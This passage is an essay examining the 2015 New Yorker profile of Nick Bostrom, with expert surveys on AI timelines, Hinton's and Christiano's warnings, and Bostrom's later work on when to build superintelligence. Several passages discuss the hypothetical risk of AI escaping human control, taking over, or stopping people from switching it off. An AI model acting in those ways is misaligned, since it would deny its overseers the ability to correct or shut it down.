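| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
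| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

Khatchadourian's date, 2050, matches the answers from the Greek group and the most-cited researchers. It is also the later end of the range "2040-2050" in the paper's abstract, and the median of an older survey that Sandberg and Bostrom took at a conference in 2011. He probably took it from one of the two groups or the abstract, but his sentence doesn't indicate which.

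The 2050 date is ten years later than the survey's overall median, but it may better summarize what AI researchers thought. More than two-fifths of the replies came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had hosted, and whose participants were committed to building it. People who considered the idea confused had less reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed twenty-eight people who had not replied, but only three responded, too few to show whether those who had stayed silent held different views.

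Khatchadourian did not use another result from the same survey that was closer to the article's subject. Respondents gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be an existential catastrophe. The enthusiasts for general intelligence were the most worried, at 24 per cent, and the most-cited researchers gave 8 per cent. Even 8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in the field saw no problem.

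### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for their work. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records eighty replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent more than twenty-five, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September as evidence that most experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat.

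Russell was one of the eighty respondents to Etzioni's survey. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Etzioni had described anything over twenty-five years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that those who chose that answer were not worried. Russell had chosen it himself and was very worried. He and Dafoe added that Etzioni could have used the same figures to announce that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

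They were right about this, and the two surveys do not conflict, because human-level machines around 2050 would be consistent with superintelligence some time after 2041. Dafoe and Russell had weaker evidence when they cited Bostrom's survey in return. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered it had given at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but only twenty-nine had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as fifteen people.

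They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near. He thought the medians in his survey were, if anything, too early. His argument depends on whether the control problem takes longer to solve than AI does. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had made the same case. Its two authors expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making them safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

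Etzioni had already given Khatchadourian a better argument than his survey, which was that early work on controlling the machines may be wasted if nobody knows what they will be like, however important the problem is. He did not press this argument in his short response. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

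### Geoffrey Hinton

At the end of the Royal Society meeting in London, where Hinton had given the keynote, Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton thought AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070". He placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless".

Earlier in the day Bostrom had complained that one camp thought controlling AI was hopeless and another thought it would be easy, so neither saw any reason to make an effort. He now asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that political systems would use it "to terrorize people", and that agencies like the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, in that case, Hinton was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian was reminded of Robert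 Oppenheimer, who had said of the atomic bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that otherwise there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

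Hinton therefore already doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves, but he later came to expect the danger sooner. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. According to the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), he had long believed a serious threat was thirty to fifty years away, and now thought it might be five to twenty. Large language models such as GPT-4 had shaken him because they could reason through several steps and explain jokes. He had always assumed the brain was better than any machine, but he began to suspect digital intelligence was already the better kind and only needed to be larger.

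Hinton has since shortened his timeline again. In October 2026 he said that people were creating "alien beings" and had "a couple of years to adapt to that", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In a Toronto lecture a month later, which Field (2026) covered in *'Sock puppets'*, he admitted that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and compared human supervision of it to asking a five-year-old "to supervise an extremely tough adult". He also said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, which is almost the same answer he gave Khatchadourian eleven years earlier.

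He no longer talks about the sweetness of discovery. In November 2026, TechRadar quoted him in a headline as saying, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it."

Hinton's estimates of the danger are rough. Constantin reports that Hinton puts the risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*, he also told the BBC that 10 per cent within ten years was not unreasonable. In September 2026 Huang, his fellow signatory of 2015, called the first figure "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang has a point about the number, since nobody knows how to calculate it. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, an argument that hardly depends on the exact percentage. The prediction he gave Khatchadourian does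 look likely to be wrong, but because the date he gave, 2070, was too late.

### The forecasts now

Forecasts from 2015 and 2026 are hard to compare, because the forecasters were dating different things.

| Forecaster | What they were dating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | A machine that does most human jobs | Even chance by 2040 |
| Sutton, January 2015 | Human-level AI | Even chance by 2040 |
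| Hinton, 2015 | "A.I." | Not before 2070 |
| Etzioni's respondents, 2016 | Superintelligence | 92.5% said more than 25 years away, or never |

Two forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Before that update, even the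 forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The institute's median expert chose the same year that Khatchadourian printed, but for a much harder task. Matching a very good worker in every desk job is harder than matching a typical worker in most jobs, so the same date now implies an earlier one for the easier task. The panel also answered in April and May, before the models of the second half of the year. The AI Futures Project was able to consider those models, and relied mainly on the speed-up it had estimated at one laboratory. But it is a small group whose members have expected rapid progress for years, and they moved their dates a long way in a single update, so the new dates may not last either.

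Some of the people in Puerto Rico are now among the most alarmed. Paul Christiano signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student at Berkeley and later helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Speaking alongside Hinton in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

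## How the article portrays Bostrom, and how readers received it

Most New Yorker readers could not judge a dispute among computer scientists about dates, and *Superintelligence* would not have helped many of them. Khatchadourian describes the book as a "dense meditation", and The Telegraph called it "a damn hard read", a line Bostrom includes among the praise on his home page. Khatchadourian made the subject easier to follow by writing about Bostrom himself and introducing many of the ideas as episodes in his life.

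### The character and the bomb

The article traces Bostrom's interest in philosophy to 1989, when he came across an anthology of nineteenth-century German thinkers in a library. He read it in a forest clearing, felt euphoric, and soon afterwards painted a picture called "The First Day". Six years later he wrote a poem in Swedish about a brave general who oversleeps, gallops after his army and sees a jet streak past him across the sky. By then he suspected that technology would make the heroic philosophy he had loved obsolete, and a reader can understand the general's similar position without knowing anything about computers.

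Khatchadourian makes similar use of Bostrom's habits. Bostrom plays audiobooks at two or three times normal speed, drinks his lunch to save time, avoids handshakes, wipes his cutlery under the tablecloth and keeps fourteen lamps in an otherwise bare office. Because he is so careful about germs, his argument about extinction feels natural coming from him, but his habits are not evidence for it.

Bostrom supplied many of the parables himself. To explain his lack of interest in conventional philosophy, he asked Khatchadourian to imagine helping to dig a subway line with a little shovel, knowing that a giant bulldozer will arrive tomorrow. It might be better to stop digging and put up a signpost for the bulldozer, which stands for superintelligence. In *Letter from Utopia*, a conversation with Bostrom, the interviewer credits the thought experiments and "lucid prose" of *Superintelligence* with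 prompting an interest in the literary side of public intellectuals' work. Parables can clarify a claim, but they don't make it more likely to be true. The subway parable works only if superintelligence is coming soon, which Etzioni and Feigenbaum denied.

The atomic bomb appears in all three parts of the article. On the first page, Khatchadourian quotes Bostrom as saying that people facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". Later he reports that Bostrom dates the first scientific analysis of existential risk to 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The second part ends with Leo Szilard's walk, and Geoffrey Hinton echoes Oppenheimer near the end of the third.

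The comparison with the atomic bomb gave readers a real case in which a difficult theory led to mass killing within a few years, but it is weak in other ways. The physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and a study concluded that the idea was "unreasonable" for the weapons then in development. Nobody had such equations for superintelligence. A bomb also has no aims of its own, so the danger comes from whoever controls it, whereas Bostrom mainly feared a machine that nobody could control. Hinton's worry about governments using AI to terrorise people is closer to the history of the bomb than Bostrom's.

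### Transhumanism and the wish not to die

Khatchadourian traces Bostrom's ideas to an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who hoped to eliminate disease, suffering and death, perhaps by altering genes or uploading minds into computers. They wanted people to build superintelligence because they thought it would help achieve these goals. Bostrom joined the discussions in 1996, while he was studying in London, and a year later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic.

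At the Royal Society, Khatchadourian noticed a leather band around Bostrom's ankle. Its buckle carried the contact details of Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona that will store his body in liquid nitrogen after his death, in the hope that someone can one day revive him or upload his mind. Daniel Hill, a friend from graduate school, said Bostrom's interest in science grew out of "his understandable desire to live forever, basically".

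Khatchadourian finds this longing throughout Bostrom's papers. He wonders whether Bostrom credits machines with "nearly divine abilities" out of thoroughness or out of "transhumanist longings". His vocabulary favours the second explanation, since he writes of "omens", a "seer", "messianic urgency" and a "digital god". Jaron Lanier's charge that the debate is really about religion takes up only a few lines, but readers could easily have picked up the same idea from Khatchadourian's word choice.

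The wish to live for ever does not explain Bostrom's fears, since people without it have shared them and people with it do not generally do so. Khatchadourian himself quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines "to take control", and Norbert Wiener, the father of cybernetics, who said that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". Both reached these views independently of the Extropians. Stuart Russell came to the problem from mainstream computer science. Goertzel is a transhumanist, yet he published objections to *Superintelligence*, in the journal of an institute that Bostrom had co-founded. If anything, a man who hopes that superintelligence will save him from death has a motive to play down its dangers.

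Bostrom's transhumanist background explains some of his premises much better than others. His largest estimates of the loss from extinction count minds running on computers as people, an idea transhumanists accepted more readily than most. His association with them also helps explain why he was writing about superintelligence in the 1990s, when few AI researchers were. This background is a good reason to examine his assumptions about digital minds more closely, but it has no bearing on whether a machine with almost any goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off.

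In Khatchadourian's defence, a profile has to explain a person as well as report what he thinks. Readers who couldn't check Bostrom's forecasts were entitled to know what he hoped for. Bostrom was open about his hopes, and reminded Khatchadourian that his background was "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". Khatchadourian also doesn't treat the biography as settling whether Bostrom is right. He ends the second part with Russell, who said that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

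### What the portrait leaves out

The decision not to name Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to defend. Khatchadourian says that Bostrom brought analytic rigour to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought, but doesn't say that Yudkowsky wrote much of it. He alludes to Yudkowsky only by mentioning "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I." Goertzel's review, published at about the same time, covered *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's *From AI to Zombies* together. Perhaps Khatchadourian wanted a single central character. The omission makes Bostrom look more solitary than he was, and his ideas more academic in origin.

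Khatchadourian describes the Extropian list fondly as "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking", and quotes Anders Sandberg comparing it to the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. A writer today would find it hard to be so indulgent, because Bostrom had sent that list the racist email for which he apologised in 2023.

### The great palace

Despite its focus on doom, the article ends with Bostrom's hopes. At the Royal Society he told the researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. Walking through St. James's Park afterwards, he said that people talk more about the risks than the benefits partly because it is more useful to describe pitfalls than to decide how to "furnish the great palace a thousand years from now". He was also wary of guessing what would be best for minds much greater than his own, and said that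 great apes considering whether to become human might have thought mainly of the bananas.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would make life worth living if technology had solved humanity's problems and machines did every job better than people. His home page introduces the book with a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure and has no idea what to do with it. On the same page, he complains that instead of using the years since *Superintelligence* to prepare, "we mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips." By September 2025, he was saying of AI progress, "It's all happening now" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

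Bostrom then surprised some of his admirers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of forty years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

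(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Few people would accept a 96 per cent chance of dying today for a small chance of living to 1,400, and Bostrom does not base his argument on this model. He then adds that the risk falls as safety research advances, and gives distant years less weight than near ones. With these changes, waiting often makes sense, but usually for less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

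This differs sharply from Bostrom's position in 2015, when he thought the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction was worth almost anything. The main change is in whose interests he counts. The new paper covers only people who already exist, so it leaves out the 10⁵² possible future lives that had justified waiting centuries for a small gain in safety. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that his planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he had already considered whether people ought to accelerate or delay superintelligence.

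Those qualifications did not satisfy everyone. The statistician Olle Häggström had once suggested that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In *full speed ahead*, he now called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as holding that superintelligence may be worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species. That phrase understates the risk in the paper's model, in which a 97 per cent chance can be acceptable. By November 2026, Bostrom's assumption about mortality had become a headline in International Business Times UK, *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

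Khatchadourian's emphasis on death looks shrewder now than it did in 2015, because the wish to go on living, then a trait of Bostrom's, has since become a premise of his argument.

### Readers in November 2015

The New Yorker sold an average of 1,071,980 copies an issue in the first half of 2015, according to audited figures in the trade newsletter min (2015). Subscribers bought 97 per cent of them, so very few people can have bought the issue for this article. The magazine's website had 14.6 million visitors in July, a record for that month. It is not known how many of these people read an article this long.

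Newsletters and link collections soon spread the profile further. NextDraft's *Barbied Wire* put it next to an item about a talking Barbie doll that recorded children's conversations. The Browser's *Nick Bostrom, Fingerprints, Cynthia Payne, Islamic State, Cars, Class, Antidepressants, Containers* also included it and gave its length as 12,400 words. The warmest institutional response came from the Future of Life Institute, where Conn called it "a highly recommended read" and pointed out that it quoted the institute's own Max Tegmark. Bostrom was one of the institute's advisers, so this response is weak evidence of opinion outside his circle.

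Independent readers mostly praised the writing but did not endorse the argument. The physicist Steve Hsu, who often met Bostrom at conferences, thought the profile long but very well done. He regarded most futurism as entertainment, much like science fiction, and doubted that anyone could predict technology far ahead, but he considered Bostrom smarter and more careful than the usual futurist. The Afflictor blog post *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines* called the article "the best profile yet of the philosopher". The blogger disagreed with Khatchadourian's statement that Bostrom prefers to be a cartographer rather than a polemicist, and thought him "clearly both".

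Bill Benzon barely discussed Bostrom in *Horikoshi among us today* (2015). He quoted the exchange in which Hinton says that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet", and asked whether the Japanese aircraft designer Horikoshi had felt the same about building planes. He added that he thought Bostrom was wrong about superintelligent machines, "but that's another issue". He was interested in Hinton as a scientist who expected harm from his work and carried on, which readers can recognize without accepting anything in Bostrom's book.

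None of these writers examined Bostrom's reasoning in detail. Critics who did, such as Goertzel and Etzioni, challenged the book or the poll of experts.

### One warning among many

Anyone following the subject would already have met most of the article's ideas. The Atlantic had interviewed Bostrom in March 2012 under the headline "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". The interviewer, Ross Andersen, also wrote an essay on human extinction for Aeon, "Omens". Khatchadourian gave his article's first part the same title. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, collected an extract from *Superintelligence* in Slate, a review in Reason and an article in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

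Famous people had drawn far more attention. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking warned that it could end the human race. In January 2015 the website Edge published essays by nearly 200 public intellectuals on machines that think. Its question cited Hawking's warning and Bostrom's "superintelligence", as recorded in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation.)

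Readers of general magazines may still have had worries other than extinction. A correspondent in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2015) that March disputed John Lanchester's claim that robots would take all the jobs only if people let them. A long and patient account of the extinction argument was probably new to that audience.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the best measure of the wider trend. Eric Horvitz, its second author, also organised the Asilomar panel. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles, published from January 1986 to the spring of 2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked which hopes and fears from a list of specific ones it contained.

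Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the machines more than tripled since the 1980s. Posts on the discussion site Reddit showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015. "Doomsday" was already among the subject keywords linked with AI in the newspaper from 2010 to 2015.

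The tripling is based on limited data. The workers marked only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years of coverage, fewer than eight a year on average, and a paragraph counted if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear. Journalists who mention a fear may also be reporting someone else's view rather than their own.

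Even a firmer figure would not show what effect Khatchadourian's article had. The rise began years before he published, and the data end about six months afterwards. Those months followed the remarks by Musk and Hawking, the Puerto Rico letter and the rapid advances in deep learning, any of which could have affected coverage more. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the growth after 2009 unclear. They also counted what one newspaper printed, and nobody surveyed New Yorker subscribers before and after the issue arrived.

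Readers have continued to use the article as a reference. The readings for a course at the University of Southern California include a copy printed in April 2020, and an online encyclopedia's entry on Bostrom cites the article repeatedly, including for his schooldays and his early interest in the philosopher W. V. Quine. Bostrom still links to it for background, as "New Yorker profile (old)".

In November 2023 the magazine returned to the subject with Joshua Rothman's profile of Geoffrey Hinton, "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built".
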